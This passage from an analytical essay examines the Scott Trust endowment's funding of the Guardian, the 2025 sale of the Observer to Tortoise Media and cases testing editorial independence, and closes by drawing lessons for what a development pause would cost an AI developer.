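The medium-term fund and the cash came to £188m, enough for more than five years at the 2017/18 outflow of £36m. GMG could therefore leave the long-term investments alone through most market crashes.

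Suppose shares and other long-term investments fall by 30% and take three years to recover. An owner that needs £36m a year and has no ready cash must sell investments each year that were worth £51m before the fall. Over three years it gives up about £46m that it would have kept by waiting. Holding bonds and cash protects against this, but they usually earn less than shares. If they earn four percentage points less, holding £188m in them costs about £7.5m a year.

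An AI developer that wanted to pause for two or three years would face a simpler choice. It would need to keep nearly all the money for the pause in cash and short-term bonds, because it could not wait for markets to recover from a fall.

### Whether the endowment weakened discipline

Critics argue that the overspending lasted because GMG, unlike a publisher without a fund, did not have to explain an £86m outflow to its bank. The timing supports them. When Andrew Miller, Pemsel's predecessor, took over in 2010, he warned that losses of £100,000 a day would exhaust the Guardian's resources within five years, and he made cuts. After GMG received the Auto Trader money, the cash used by operations rose by more than a third in the following year and by almost another third the year after. Rusbridger had said that the aim was "to have sustainable losses", according to the Columbia Journalism Review,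 but nobody seems to have been responsible for stopping the spending when it passed a sustainable level.

An endowment may not be worse in this respect than other kinds of spare money. The Daily Mail's print sales helped to pay for Mail Online's own American expansion, for which it reportedly hired 410 extra journalists. BuzzFeed, which had no endowment, missed its 2015 budget by $80m. Many publishers believed at the time that a huge online audience would eventually bring in enough advertising, and those that could afford to bet on it did so.

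From 2016 the fund was useful. GMG used about £250m of cash over the four years in the table, which let it avoid compulsory redundancies, gave it time to discover that readers would pay voluntarily, and helped it reduce its outflow to a level the endowment could sustain. Pemsel and Viner also replaced some of the missing outside pressure by announcing a deadline, so that outsiders would know if they missed it.

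Luck also helped the fund recover from £765m to £1.03bn in 2016/17, the year of the heaviest spending. The sale of the Ascential stake raised £239m, and the long-term investments returned 20.6%. The Scott Trust attributed about a third of that return to currency movements, mainly the fall in the pound after the Brexit referendum. With an ordinary 3% return and no stake to sell, the fund would have ended the year at about £690m, and the £29m outflow that GMG called sustainable in 2019 would have been too high.

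A spending limit might have prevented most of the damage. If the Trust had capped the draw at 4% of the fund in 2014, GMG would have had to start cutting a year or more earlier and would have saved over £70m by April 2016. But the same cap would have blocked the £100m that GMG spent in 2016/17, some of which paid for the cuts. A workable limit would need an exception for the one-off costs of getting back under it, and managers who wanted to keep spending would have an incentive to label ordinary costs as one-off.

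## 2019–2026: The endowment as a reserve, and the sale of the Observer

GMG used £29m of cash in 2018/19, the year it announced that the Guardian had broken even. The Scott Trust has since adopted a stricter target, and said in its 2024/25 accounts that GMG aims to "break even on a cash basis", meaning that each year's revenue should cover that year's running costs. The target excludes strategic investments, such as new products and technology, which the endowment pays for. The endowment also helps GMG through shocks such as a sudden fall in advertising.

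Universities usually spend a fairly steady share of their endowments every year. The Trust's fund is meant to work more like a household's savings, because GMG should need nothing from it in a year with no shocks and no new projects. GMG has not got there yet, but the gap has been closing:

| Year to March | Revenue, £m | Revenue from online readers, £m | GMG cash outflow, £m | Endowment at year end, £m |
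|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 257.8 | 88.2 | 36.5 | 1,275 |
| 2025 | 275.9 | 107.3 | 24.3 | 1,246 |
| 2026 | 282 | 126 | lower than in 2025 | about 1,350 |

The figures for 2026 come from Ponsford, who reported that the outflow fell again that year.

In 2023/24 the fund had to cover both a fall in advertising revenue and GMG's continued investment in expanding its American business. Advertising revenue fell by 12.8%, or about £9m, according to the trade magazine Printweek, while income from online readers rose by only £6m. A publisher that had to balance its books that year would probably have postponed its American plans.

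The plans seem to have worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Guardian's US revenue grew by 25% in each of the next two years, to $81m, and that US profits rose by 56% and then by 41%. The profit figures are harder to interpret because they depend on how much of the cost of journalism produced in London GMG charges to the American business. Revenue also grew more slowly in pounds, by 14% in 2025/26 according to Ponsford's figures, probably in part because the pound rose against the dollar.

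Online readers worldwide paid 43% more in 2025/26 than they had two years earlier. Tobitt (2026), in *Viner says Guardian has seen decade of booming foreign and reader revenue*, reported that Katharine Viner told a conference of news publishers this income had grown "from zero ten years ago". That is roughly right for voluntary contributions, though it leaves out the small membership scheme of 2014. The share of revenue from outside Britain rose from 8% to more than 40% over the same decade.

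Total revenue grew by only 2% in 2025/26, but GMG had lost about £18m of print revenue by selling the Observer. Excluding the Observer, revenue rose by about £24m, or 9%, with £19m of that coming from online readers.

### What counts as a strategic investment

Ole Jacob Sunde, the Trust's chair, wrote that "much of" the £24.3m outflow in 2024/25 was deliberate investment in journalism and technology, according to MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Reports Worldwide Revenue Hike*. Examples in the accounts include the recipe app and the Filter, a guide to products and shopping. If so, the rest was an ordinary shortfall, and GMG was still missing its target.

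The target also depends on what GMG chooses to call an investment. In 2025 Viner revealed that the Trust's board had agreed to fund a multi-year transformation programme, known internally as Project Berger. It is supposed to make the Guardian more visual, digital and global, mainly through video and audio. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Guardian to create 55 new jobs in digital and global push* that GMG would create about 55 permanent jobs in Britain, the United States and Australia within a year.

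It is odd to fund permanent jobs with temporary money. At an illustrative £80,000 each, 55 jobs cost £4.4m a year. If the new videos attract enough readers and advertisers, revenue will cover that by the time the programme ends. If they don't, GMG will have to cut the jobs or ask the Trust to keep paying. At a real return of 3%, paying £4.4m a year permanently would take £147m of the endowment.

GMG also described its expansion before 2016 as an investment in the future, and that expansion ended with the loss of 450 positions. Project Berger is much smaller, and GMG's finances are far stronger this time. The Trust now lists among its principal risks the possibility that GMG will outgrow "the funding capacity provided by The Scott Trust", and both boards approve five-year plans and yearly budgets. But a board that wants to know whether the ordinary business breaks even still has to rely on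 someone's judgment about which costs belong to it.

### How much the fund can pay

The Scott Trust Endowment aims to earn five percentage points more than inflation each year, measured over at least ten years. It reported a return of 6.3% a year over the ten years to March 2025, against a target of 8.2%. At that rate £100 grew to £184, compared with £220 if it had met the target.

The endowment's board put the miss down to inflation, which pushes the target up automatically. That explains some of it. But the fund also fell well behind its benchmark in the last two of those years, and the benchmark faced the same inflation. The yearly returns are in the 2024/25 report and in The Scott Trust Endowment's *Performance Report 2023/24*:

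| Year to March | Endowment's return | Benchmark's return |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −3.4% | −4.0% |
| 2021 | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| 2022 | 14.9% | 7.1% |
| 2023 | −2.4% | −2.4% |
| 2024 | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 1.5% | 8.6% |

The endowment's shortfall against its benchmark in 2024/25 was worth about £90m, nearly four times as much as GMG used that year. The managers who pick shares for the endowment contributed most to the shortfall, and private investments had contributed most the year before. Two bad years may be bad luck, since over the full ten years the fund trailed its benchmark by only 0.4 percentage points a year. Still, the choice of investments can matter more to the Guardian's future than a round of budget cuts, even though far fewer people argue about it.

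The ten-year figures give an estimate of the sustainable draw. A target of 8.2% that includes five points above inflation implies inflation of 3.2% a year. The real return is therefore 1.063 divided by 1.032, minus 1, or about 3.0%. Applied to the £1,246m in the fund in March 2025:

D = rE = 0.030 × £1,246m ≈ £37m

Had the fund met its target, the real return would have been close to 5% and the sustainable draw about £62m.

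By this measure, GMG's outflow of £36.5m in 2023/24 was almost equal to the sustainable draw. If the Trust's own spending that year was near the £4.8m it spent the year after, the two together slightly exceeded it. In 2024/25 they used £29m, about £8m less than the sustainable draw. GMG's outflow alone fell from almost four times the sustainable draw in 2015/16 to about two-thirds of it in 2024/25.

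The £37m figure, however, depends heavily on which ten years are used. The same calculation a year earlier, with a ten-year return of 7.5% and a target of 7.9%, gives a real return of about 4.5% and a sustainable draw of £57m. Most of the £20m difference arose because the ten-year window moved forward a year, dropping a 13.5% return in 2014/15 and adding a 1.5% return in 2024/25.

The fund's ten-year return will probably rise next, to nearly 8%. The fund grew by about £100m in 2025/26 even after the Trust took money out, so it must have returned roughly 10% to 12% that year. In the ten-year calculation, 2025/26 replaces 2015/16, when the fund lost 4%. Anyone who used the ten-year return to set the budget would conclude that the Guardian could spend well over £50m a year.

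A board that raised and lowered its spending with these figures would hire people after good years and dismiss them after bad ones. Continuing to assume 3% would be safer, and gives about £40m a year on a fund of £1.35bn. The fund has returned 6.5% a year since it began in 2008, or about 3.2% after inflation, which supports a similar rate. That period includes a financial crisis and a pandemic.

### The Observer changes hands

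The Observer, first published in 1791, is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. GMG bought it in 1993 from Lonrho, a conglomerate with mining interests in Africa, and it became the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. It kept its own editor and much of its character, but relied on the Guardian for many other things, including its online presence.

In 2024 GMG began negotiating to sell the Observer to Tortoise Media, an online news start-up co-founded by James Harding, a former editor of The Times. Journalists at the Guardian and the Observer went on strike for 48 hours in the first week of December. The boards of GMG and the Scott Trust approved the sale in principle on 6 December, according to ABC News' *Sale of UK's Observer, world's oldest Sunday newspaper*. Tortoise took over the paper on 22 April 2025, Press Gazette reported.

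Tortoise paid for the Observer in cash and shares. Neither side had announced the total price when the deal was signed, according to City AM's *Tortoise Media acquires Observer newspaper as deal finalised*. Tortoise also promised to keep printing the paper on Sundays and to invest £25m in it over five years. The Irish Times reported the £25m figure in *Guardian owner agrees Observer sale to Tortoise for £25m investment* (2024).

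The Scott Trust, the seller, supplied £5m of that £25m as its share of the investment in Tortoise, according to ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold*. Other investors therefore had to find £20m, or £4m a year. The Observer's yearly revenue was between £16m and £18m, depending on the report. An extra £5m a year is a lot for a paper of that size, but it's less than a fifth of what GMG and the Trust together used in 2024/25.

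The Trust received 9% of Tortoise and a seat on each of its two boards, one commercial and one editorial. Tortoise promised to honour the Trust's liberal values and journalistic standards in its editorial code. The seats let the Trust hear about trouble early and argue its case, but it has little power to block decisions. Blocking a change to a British company's constitution, for example, normally takes more than 25% of the votes. If Tortoise ran short of money and wanted to drop the printed paper, the Trust would have to rely on the promises in the sale contract, and a promise to keep printing is hard to enforce if the company can't afford to print.

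Tortoise also agreed to pay GMG for printing, distribution and marketing for five years, Press Gazette reported. The arrangement lets GMG spread its print costs over the Guardian and the Observer, and it meant Tortoise did not have to build a distribution network before publishing its first Observer.

### Whether the fund could have kept it

Staff who opposed the sale argued that an owner with more than £1bn in investments could easily have afforded to keep the paper. They were right about the finances. Tortoise's £25m was 2% of the endowment. If the Trust had spent the same amount on the Observer, the sustainable draw would have fallen by about £0.75m a year, and the Trust spent a fifth of the money anyway. The £5m a year would also have fitted within the £8m to spare in 2024/25, the year the Trust and GMG reviewed the paper's ownership and agreed to sell it.

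A fund of this size could easily afford a one-off investment of £25m, but if the Observer had then gone on needing £5m a year, the Trust would have had to devote about £167m of the endowment to it permanently. Nobody could know in 2024 whether the paper would need that continuing support. Print sales were falling across the industry, and the Observer had almost no digital business of its own to replace them.

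Management mostly gave reasons for the sale other than being unable to afford the paper. The Trust said the Guardian and the Observer faced "different challenges which need different solutions". Anna Bateson, GMG's chief executive, said the investment would protect the Observer's future online and in print (InPublishing's *Observer sale agreed*). Viner acknowledged how unsettling the period had been for staff but called the deal "the best possible way forward", according to The Independent's *Sale of Observer newspaper to Tortoise Media agreed*.

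There is a good but unflattering argument for these statements. As long as the same people ran both papers, the Observer was always likely to come second, because GMG wanted to spend its money and its managers' time on a global, digital Guardian. A new video team in New York might bring in readers from all over the world, which a British Sunday paper could not do. In 2025/26 the Guardian's income from online readers grew by more than the Observer's entire yearly revenue. Tortoise had far less money, but the Observer would be its main business.

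The Trust weakened its case for the sale by remarking that the Observer's digital presence was "long overdue". GMG had owned the paper for 32 years, including the whole period in which newspapers moved to the web, and had chosen to publish the Observer's journalism on the Guardian's site. The Trust was therefore offering a new owner to fix a problem it had allowed to develop. This doesn't make the sale wrong, but it gave the staff reason to ask why the investment could only begin once someone else owned the paper.

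The endowment let GMG sell the Observer on its own terms. A company short of cash might have had to take the highest bid from anyone, or close the paper. The Trust could accept shares as part of the price, put in its own money and insist on an editorial code. It could also have waited a year or two for a buyer the journalists liked better, which is another reason the speed of the decision annoyed them.

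### What the Trust has to protect

The Trust's main purpose and the rule that 75% of directors must approve a sale apply only to the Guardian. The Observer plainly falls within the Trust's second purpose, promoting press freedom and liberal journalism, but the directors can pursue that purpose by owning a newspaper, selling it to someone they think will run it well, or paying for journalism training, as they do through a charity, the Guardian Foundation.

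So the Trust's purpose allowed the directors either to sell the Observer or to keep it. They could not reasonably have claimed that their duty to the Guardian forced them to sell, because investing 2% of the fund would not have endangered the Guardian. The journalists could not claim that the Trust had broken its rules either, so they could change the decision only by persuading the directors or striking.

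The 1936 deed, at least on paper, also covered the Manchester Evening News, but by 1992 the statement of purpose named only the Guardian. GMG sold the Evening News in 2010 and the Observer in 2025. The Guardian's owner could use its other papers to support the Guardian but had no duty to support them in return.

Jobs have no special protection either, even at the Guardian. Its editorial staff fell from 913 to 865 in the year after March 2025, through redundancies and transfers connected with the sale, while the endowment grew by £100m. Some of the staff understandably found this hard to accept. But a fund that has to last for ever will often grow while the organisation it supports makes cuts, because it needs some of the gains from good years to make up for bad ones.

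An AI developer that set up a fund for a pause would have to word the fund's purpose just as carefully. If the purpose were to keep the company in business, its directors could properly end the pause as soon as it put the company at risk.

### The Observer under Tortoise

GMG told staff that the deal would cause no job losses, according to The Media Leader, but many did not want to move to Tortoise, and only part of the newsroom did. Press Gazette reported that at least a third of the Observer's 70 editorial staff took redundancy or moved to jobs at the Guardian. A Journalism.co.uk article, *What happens when five seasoned journalists embrace the creator economy?*, put voluntary redundancies alone at around 60% of the journalists. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless they count different groups.

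No sport, business or international journalists transferred, presumably because the Guardian's desks had covered those subjects for both papers. Tortoise had to build those teams itself, along with a commercial department. Some of the £25m must therefore have gone on replacing what the Guardian had provided, which left less for anything new.

Freelances had less choice, because their contracts with the Guardian's publisher ended at the transfer. Tortoise offered them new contracts on the same terms until 31 March 2026, when it would review them. One person quoted by Press Gazette complained that a paper that regularly reported on the gig economy was throwing "overboard" dozens of people on zero-hours and other insecure contracts. The Trust had said that protecting jobs was one of its priorities in the talks, but the protection for these contributors lasted less than a year after the sale.

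The new owner built the digital business that the Observer had lacked. It set up a separate website and newsletters, and at the end of November 2025 launched a digital subscription that also covers Tortoise's own journalism, according to MediaCat's *The Observer*. In its first months under the new owner, the paper published a popular investigation by Chloe Hadjimatheou into alleged fabrications in *The Salt Path*, Raynor Winn's bestselling memoir. The Audiencers' *Inside The Observer’s first digital subscription* called this story and its spin-offs the biggest single cause of growth since the subscription launched, but said that keeping subscribers depends on how widely they read rather than on any one story.

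Richard Furness, the Observer's co-chief executive, told Press Gazette at the end of 2025 that the paper was gaining readers, subscribers and market share, and that he was happy with print sales. His job gave him a strong reason to sound positive in public, and the subscription was only weeks old. He also called it a multi-year project, which is a fairer description. Tortoise's £25m investment and its services agreement with GMG are due to run until about the spring of 2030. After that the Observer will need to cover its costs or find more investors, and it may no longer have the use of the Guardian's delivery vans.

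Some of the journalists who left have done well on their own. Five people from the Observer's New Review team started a newsletter-led publication, The Nerve, and passed their three-month targets within a week. Tobitt (2026), in *The Nerve reaches 5,000 paying subscribers in first year*, reported in September 2026 that it was now said to be financially sustainable, without an endowment. But it is tiny compared with a national newspaper, and its founders had built their reputations over years at the Observer, while GMG was funding the paper.

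## How far editorial decisions were protected from advertisers, owners and funders

The Scott Trust has to keep the Guardian independent as well as solvent, and independence is much harder to check. The accounts show the paper's losses, but there is no record of the stories an editor dropped to please an advertiser or an owner. The most useful evidence comes from public disputes in which someone powerful objected to the paper's reporting.

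### HSBC, the Guardian and the Telegraph

In February 2015 the Guardian and other news organisations published stories based on leaked files from HSBC's Swiss private bank. The Guardian alleged that the bank routinely let clients withdraw "bricks" of cash, often in currencies of little use in Switzerland, according to Fortune's *Report accuses HSBC of helping wealthy clients dodge taxes* (2015). According to The Irish Times' *HSBC apology adverts give pause for thought*, HSBC at first told the consortium of journalists behind the project that the data was stolen and that they should destroy it. When the stories appeared, HSBC admitted past failures of compliance and control.

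HSBC also stopped advertising in the Guardian. A spokesperson for the paper said the bank had put the relationship "on pause" while its lawyers were discussing the stories with Guardian journalists (Ponsford and Turvill, *HSBC*). The head of HSBC called such decisions "common sense", because an advert next to hostile coverage is poor value, and denied trying to influence anyone's reporting (Naharnet, *HSBC Bank Boss Defends Ad Bans as 'Just Common Sense'*). That is a good reason to keep an advert away from a particular story, but a weaker one for stopping advertising while lawyers are still arguing about what the paper will print, though the marketing staff may have known that hostile coverage was coming.

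Neither side gave a figure for the Guardian's loss. HSBC spent about £5.1m on advertising in all the national papers in the year to August 2014, so the Guardian's share was probably far smaller. Even the full £5.1m would have been less than a tenth of the cash that GMG's operations used in 2014/15.

The Telegraph had faced a similar choice in 2012. Peter Oborne, its chief political commentator, resigned and made his reasons public a week after the Swiss stories appeared. Oborne (2015) writes in *Why I have resigned from the Telegraph* that the paper spent three months investigating HSBC accounts in Jersey and ran six articles in November 2012. He says the coverage then stopped, reporters were ordered to destroy their emails and documents, and lawyers for the owners, the Barclay brothers, became involved. HSBC suspended its advertising for about a year. One former executive called the bank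 "the advertiser you literally cannot afford to offend", and Oborne says the paper discouraged critical stories about it from early 2013.

Much of this comes from people Oborne did not name, and the Telegraph called his article "astonishing and unfounded". But Ramsay (2015), in *Was Peter Oborne right about the Telegraph's coverage of the HSBC scandal?*, tested part of it by counting articles on newspaper websites in the week the Swiss story broke. The Telegraph published 16 that mentioned the scandal. The Times, the Financial Times and the Independent each published more than twice as many, and the Guardian and the Daily Mail more than four times as many. Of the Telegraph's 16, twelve were about politicians, three were about the tax authority and one was about HSBC itself, reporting an apology by the bank's chief executive.

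Party politics may explain some of this, since the Telegraph leans Conservative and many of its articles criticised Labour's handling of the affair. But the Mail also leans Conservative, and it covered the story heavily.

HSBC withdrew its advertising from both the Guardian and the Telegraph after similar reporting, which makes the two papers unusually easy to compare. If Oborne is right, only the Telegraph gave way. He says it was still very profitable, so a more likely explanation than financial need is that the Barclays stood to lose income if HSBC stayed away, while nobody at the Scott Trust did.

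However, the Mail, the Times and the Financial Times also had owners who could take profits, and they covered the HSBC scandal. They ran less risk than the Guardian, because the story was already out and HSBC could hardly stop advertising everywhere. Their coverage still suggests that a newspaper doesn't need a trust to report on a large advertiser.

The Telegraph may once have kept advertisers from influencing its news coverage under a private owner. Charles Moore, its editor until the Barclays bought it in 2004, told Oborne that advertisers had no such influence in his time, but the Telegraph's chief executive told Oborne that the practice had a long history there. *Lessons from Oborne* (Phillips, 2015) dates the paper's decline to shortly after the sale. If Moore and Phillips are right, the Telegraph's problem was a change of private owner, and it had no protection against getting a worse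 one. The Guardian has that protection because nobody can buy it unless 75% of the Trust's directors agree.

### Phone hacking

The phone-hacking investigation is stronger evidence for trust ownership, because the rest of the British press mostly did not pursue the story. Reporters and private investigators working for the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid owned by Rupert Murdoch's News International, had hacked the phones of thousands of people, including celebrities, politicians and victims of crime. Nick Davies began to reveal the scale of the hacking in the Guardian in 2009.

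News International controlled about 40% of the British newspaper market, and people had good reason to fear it. In 2003 the MP Chris Bryant got a former editor of the News of the World to admit that the paper paid police officers for information. Six months later the paper exposed Bryant's private life.

In ProMarket's *Alan Rusbridger*, Rusbridger described the pressure on the Guardian over its reporting of phone hacking at the News of the World. The company behind the tabloid was aggressive from the start. The police announced an inquiry and ended it within hours, and the press regulator sided with the News of the World, for which it had to apologise two years later. The story gained wide attention in July 2011, when the Guardian reported that the News of the World had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, an abducted schoolgirl. The tabloid closed soon afterwards.

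Rusbridger said the story took about seven years. The Guardian has not published its cost, but at an illustrative £150,000 a year for a senior reporter, lawyers and expenses, seven years would cost about £1m. Almost any national newspaper could have paid that, but few editors could have kept a reporter on one story for so long with so little to show.

The editor's control of his budget helped protect editorial decisions. Paul Myners, then GMG's chairman, told a House of Lords committee that the company took the editorial budget "largely" as given and left the number and deployment of journalists entirely to the editor (Select Committee on Communications' *Minutes of Evidence* (2008)). Asked whether managers ever wanted to spare a big advertiser such as Marks & Spencer, he said he had never been party to such a discussion. He also said the arrangement depended on the editor not becoming "a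 trust child" who kept asking for money. The editor's freedom gave Davies time for his reporting, but it also made it easier for costs to get out of control after 2014.

Rusbridger's explanation was that the Guardian had no owner and so stood outside "the proprietor's club". He was about to become the Trust's chair when he said this, but rivals made a similar point as a complaint. Liz Forgan acknowledged that they thought the Guardian's ownership protected it from the "cold winds" they faced (Ponsford, *Before Guardian phone-hacking revelations 'journalists had switched off their moral compass'*).

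Some journalists at rival papers may also have stayed silent because they feared what an investigation would find in their own newsrooms, since at least one other newspaper group had used similar methods. And it was the New York Times that checked the Guardian's work and made it hard for British officials to ignore. The Sulzberger family, which controls the New York Times, had little to fear from a British tabloid publisher. A paper needed to be free of News International's influence, and trust ownership was one way to achieve that.

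### The Snowden files

In 2013 the Guardian published stories about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, based on secret files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence analyst. This time the pressure came from the British government, whose most senior civil servant, Jeremy Heywood, told Rusbridger to stop publishing and said, "We can do this nicely or we can go to law" (Poynter's *Watch The Guardian destroy hard drives with Snowden files* (2014)).

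On 20 July, in the basement of their London office, Guardian staff used angle grinders and drills to destroy computers holding the Snowden files while GCHQ technicians watched. The government had threatened legal action that could have stopped the reporting altogether, according to The Irish Times' *Guardian reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files*. Rusbridger called the destruction largely symbolic because the Guardian would continue the work from overseas (Ponsford, 2013, *Guardian agreed to 'symbolic' destruction of Snowden hard drives*). British courts sometimes block a story before publication, which American courts almost never do.

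The pressure continued in August, when police held David Miranda, the partner of the Guardian writer Glenn Greenwald, for nine hours at Heathrow airport and seized material he was carrying. That December a senior police officer told MPs that some people might have committed offences (Poynter (2013)).

By then the Guardian had published 26 of the Snowden documents and had contacted British and American authorities more than 100 times, Press Gazette reported. The government still maintained that publication had damaged national security, according to the BBC's *Only 1% of Snowden files published*.

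The Guardian's New York office probably helped the Snowden reporting more than the Trust's constitution did. The Trust's money helped indirectly by supporting the Guardian while its American operation grew. But any publisher with a foreign office could have used it in the same way, and the Washington Post, which had private owners, also published stories from Snowden's files.

The Trust was unable to protect an earlier editor from the state. In the Sarah Tisdall affair of the 1980s, Peter Preston felt obliged to return leaked documents to the government. Victor Keegan recalled in the Reuters Institute collection that Preston later asked the Trust for guidance. An owner can support an editor in such a case and pay the legal bills, but it can't overrule a court.

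A government can also pressure the owner. The Reuters Institute's editors warned that politicians could change the laws on trusts, charities or tax to punish a newspaper. The Scott Trust has been less exposed to this since 2008, when it became an ordinary company with no special legal status to lose.

### Sponsors, foundations and the Trust's own money

HSBC, News International and the government reacted to particular stories. Funders can have a less visible influence by affecting which subjects get reporters. The Guardian has taken money from the Gates Foundation for its coverage of global development since 2010, and in 2014 it opened Guardian Labs, an agency that makes content for advertisers. Readers can see from the labels who paid for this work, but they can't tell what the paper would have covered without the money.

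Rodney Benson, a New York University professor who studies media ownership, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Rodney Benson on the Value of Publicly Backed Journalism* (2025) that foundations look for impact, such as a change in policy. News organisations can often achieve this, he said, by reaching a few decision-makers rather than a wide public. Most foundations also expect to end their funding eventually. The Guardian would survive the loss of any grant, but a project that depended on one might not. The funder therefore has some influence over that project even if it never contacts the editor.

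The Scott Trust's own spending can have a similar effect. In a letter to staff, the Scott Trust (2024) said that its restorative justice programme had supported new reporting posts in the Caribbean, South America, Africa and Britain. There is no sign that the Trust told these reporters what to write. But it made a choice about coverage by funding more journalists in those places than the Guardian would otherwise have had.

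Under the governance framework, the editor should give the Trust's chair early warning of significant reputational issues (Scott Trust). This could help an editor who will soon need support, but it also means the owner may hear about a difficult story before readers do.

The Trust has also limited advertising on principle. It once stopped the Manchester Evening News from taking sex advertisements. The ban cost £1m a year when the paper's revenue was already falling, and many commercial owners would have kept the advertisements.

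The Trust's commitment to liberal journalism sets a wider limit on editorial independence. At the 2008 hearing Lord King, a member of the committee, said that promising editorial independence while insisting on a liberal tradition sounded slightly contradictory. Myners replied that "liberal" meant values such as truth, compassion and tolerance, rather than a party, and that the Trust would keep "a weather eye" on them. As an example of the editors' freedom, he said that the Observer had broadly supported the invasion of Iraq while the Guardian, under the same owner, had not. The Trust gives its editors a great deal of freedom, but it approves their values before appointing them, and would be unlikely to choose one who wanted to make the Guardian conservative.

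### Readers and AI companies

The Trust's 2024 letter also claimed that paying readers allow the Guardian to be "independent of any outside influence", though readers are an outside influence too. Benson argues that reliance on subscriptions gives news organisations a stronger reason to pander to their audience's political views. The Guardian has a milder version of this problem, because people can read its website without paying.

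If editors commission more of the environmental stories that prompt American readers to give, they may be following their convictions, the money or both, and may not be able to tell which. The endowment gives only partial protection, because online readers now pay about three times what it could provide permanently. It could support the Guardian for a few years if the paper annoyed its readers, but not indefinitely.

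Deals with AI companies create a different conflict. In February 2025 GMG agreed to let OpenAI use Guardian journalism in ChatGPT's answers. The Guardian also reports on OpenAI, so the company is both a customer and a subject of coverage, as HSBC was. Only 13% of GMG's revenue in 2024/25 came from anyone other than readers and advertisers, so the OpenAI income cannot be very large, and GMG could manage without it.

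But unlike HSBC, an AI company has some control over how people find the Guardian, because it can decide how prominently its product names and links to the paper. The Trust's letter opposed a future in which people read AI summaries instead of visiting news websites, and warned of "a new phase in platform dominance". The endowment could replace a lost licence fee, but it could not replace readers who no longer see the Guardian's reporting. There is no public sign that the deal has changed the paper's coverage of OpenAI, though a small change, such as a slightly softer headline, would be almost impossible to detect.

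### Research on trust-owned newspapers

Gavin Ellis, a former editor-in-chief of the New Zealand Herald, has made the fullest case for trust ownership. In his doctoral thesis, *A ghost in the chair* (2012), he studied the Guardian, the Irish Times and Florida's St Petersburg Times, and found that all three had strong public service principles and business strategies designed to support their journalism. According to Scoop, his *Trust Ownership and the Future of News* (2014) extended the research to newspapers, public broadcasters and news agencies in eight countries, and argued that trusts can sustain the journalism a democracy needs.

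Ellis concluded in his thesis that a trust gives real structural protection, but that its success also depends on how skilfully the founders design it and on the personalities of the people involved. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the trust from that of having good people. He also chose the three papers because they were the most significant trust-owned papers of their kind, which means they were likely to be successful ones. Studying trusts whose papers declined or closed would be a better test of how much the structure helps.

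The Reuters Institute's 2011 collection has a similar weakness, since people who had helped to run the organisations wrote most of its case studies. Its editors were still fairly sceptical. They found that the quality of the journalism did not depend on the type of trust or charity that owned the organisation, and that a commitment to good journalism seemed to matter more. They thought trusts preserve a newspaper's existing commitments rather than create new ones.

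The largest recent comparison is *How Media Ownership Matters* by Benson, Hessérus and colleagues (2025). According to Akser's (2026) review, they examined 51 news outlets in the United States, France and Sweden and interviewed more than 100 owners, managers and editors. They divided the outlets into four groups: stock-market companies, private owners, public media and civil society organisations such as non-profits, churches and political parties. They then analysed hundreds of thousands of articles, measuring such things as the share of investigative reporting and how outlets covered their owners' businesses.

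Benson told the Columbia Journalism Review that civil society outlets gave the largest share of their top stories to investigations and public affairs, though they tended to reach small, elite audiences. This supports the general idea behind the Scott Trust. But the study did not include Britain, and its civil society group included both outlets with little money and Mediapart, a profitable French site controlled by its journalists. The group's average is therefore a poor guide to a national newspaper with an endowment of more than £1bn.

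The study also gives some reason to doubt how much protection newspapers need from their owners. Tomaz (2026), another review of *How Media Ownership Matters*, notes that the researchers found outlets seldom suppressed bad news about their owners or promoted their owners' businesses, and discussed journalists' professionalism as one reason. If private owners seldom interfere, a trust has less interference to prevent. But as Tomaz points out, articles that never appeared are hard to measure. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing each outlet with others in the same country, much as Ramsay did with the HSBC coverage.

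### One newspaper and no control group

Nobody can know what the Guardian would have published if the Scotts had kept their shares, and its editorial culture is much older than the Trust. When John Edward Taylor founded the paper in 1821, eleven backers lent him up to £100 each. Keegan records that they were to be paid interest only if the paper could afford it and had no claim on Taylor if it failed. C. P. Scott's controversial opposition to the Boer War came in 1899, when Taylor's son, a very wealthy man, owned the paper, so Scott's editorial independence began under a private owner, 37 years before the first trust deed.

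The paper's culture may even have led to the Trust's creation. John Scott gave up a fortune because he already cared about the paper's independence, and an owner who cared less would have kept the shares. So when a trust-owned newspaper does brave work, some of the credit may belong to the values of the owners who set up the trust.

The Reuters Institute's narrower claim that a trust helps an existing culture survive is easier to defend. The Telegraph had six editors between 1923 and 2004, then about six more in eleven years under the Barclays, by Oborne's count. In 2011 Keegan wrote that the Guardian had had only three in 55 years, and called this "unquestionably" a result of trust ownership. But the Telegraph's first six editors also stayed for a long time, under private owners. Long service also has risks, as Rusbridger's influence over three boards showed.

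A better study would follow many newspapers before and after they passed to trusts, and compare them with similar papers that did not. Such transfers are rare, and the owners who make them are unusual, so the study would still partly measure the owners' character. A more practical test of advertisers' influence would be to check whether the Guardian's coverage of its largest advertisers changes when they start or stop buying ads. Researchers would need advertising records for each client, which GMG could provide.

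## 2026: What a pause would cost an AI developer

The Guardian could easily do without HSBC's advertising, but an AI developer that paused could lose a much larger share of its income. The size of the loss would depend on what it stopped. It could stop training frontier models, the most capable ones, but keep selling its existing models, or it could keep training but release nothing new. It could also take its existing models off the market, which goes further than pausing development but might be necessary if customers were already using a dangerous model.

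| Kind of pause | Costs that stop | Costs that continue | Income that falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting frontier training | Computing power for training, once contracts allow | Staff, safety research, serving customers | Sales, gradually, as rivals' models improve |
| Withholding new releases | Launch costs | Almost everything, including training | Sales, gradually, for the same reason |
| Withdrawing models from sale | Customer support, and any computing power not under contract | Staff and computing contracts | Nearly all sales, at once |

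Withholding releases costs more than halting training if sales fall equally fast, because the developer keeps paying to train models it can't sell. But the developer would have a newer model ready when the pause ended, so its sales would probably recover sooner. Withholding releases doesn't protect against dangers that arise during training or internal testing, as one did at OpenAI in 2026.

### Anthropic's income and costs

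Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful example because it published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It has not announced a long pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down alone.

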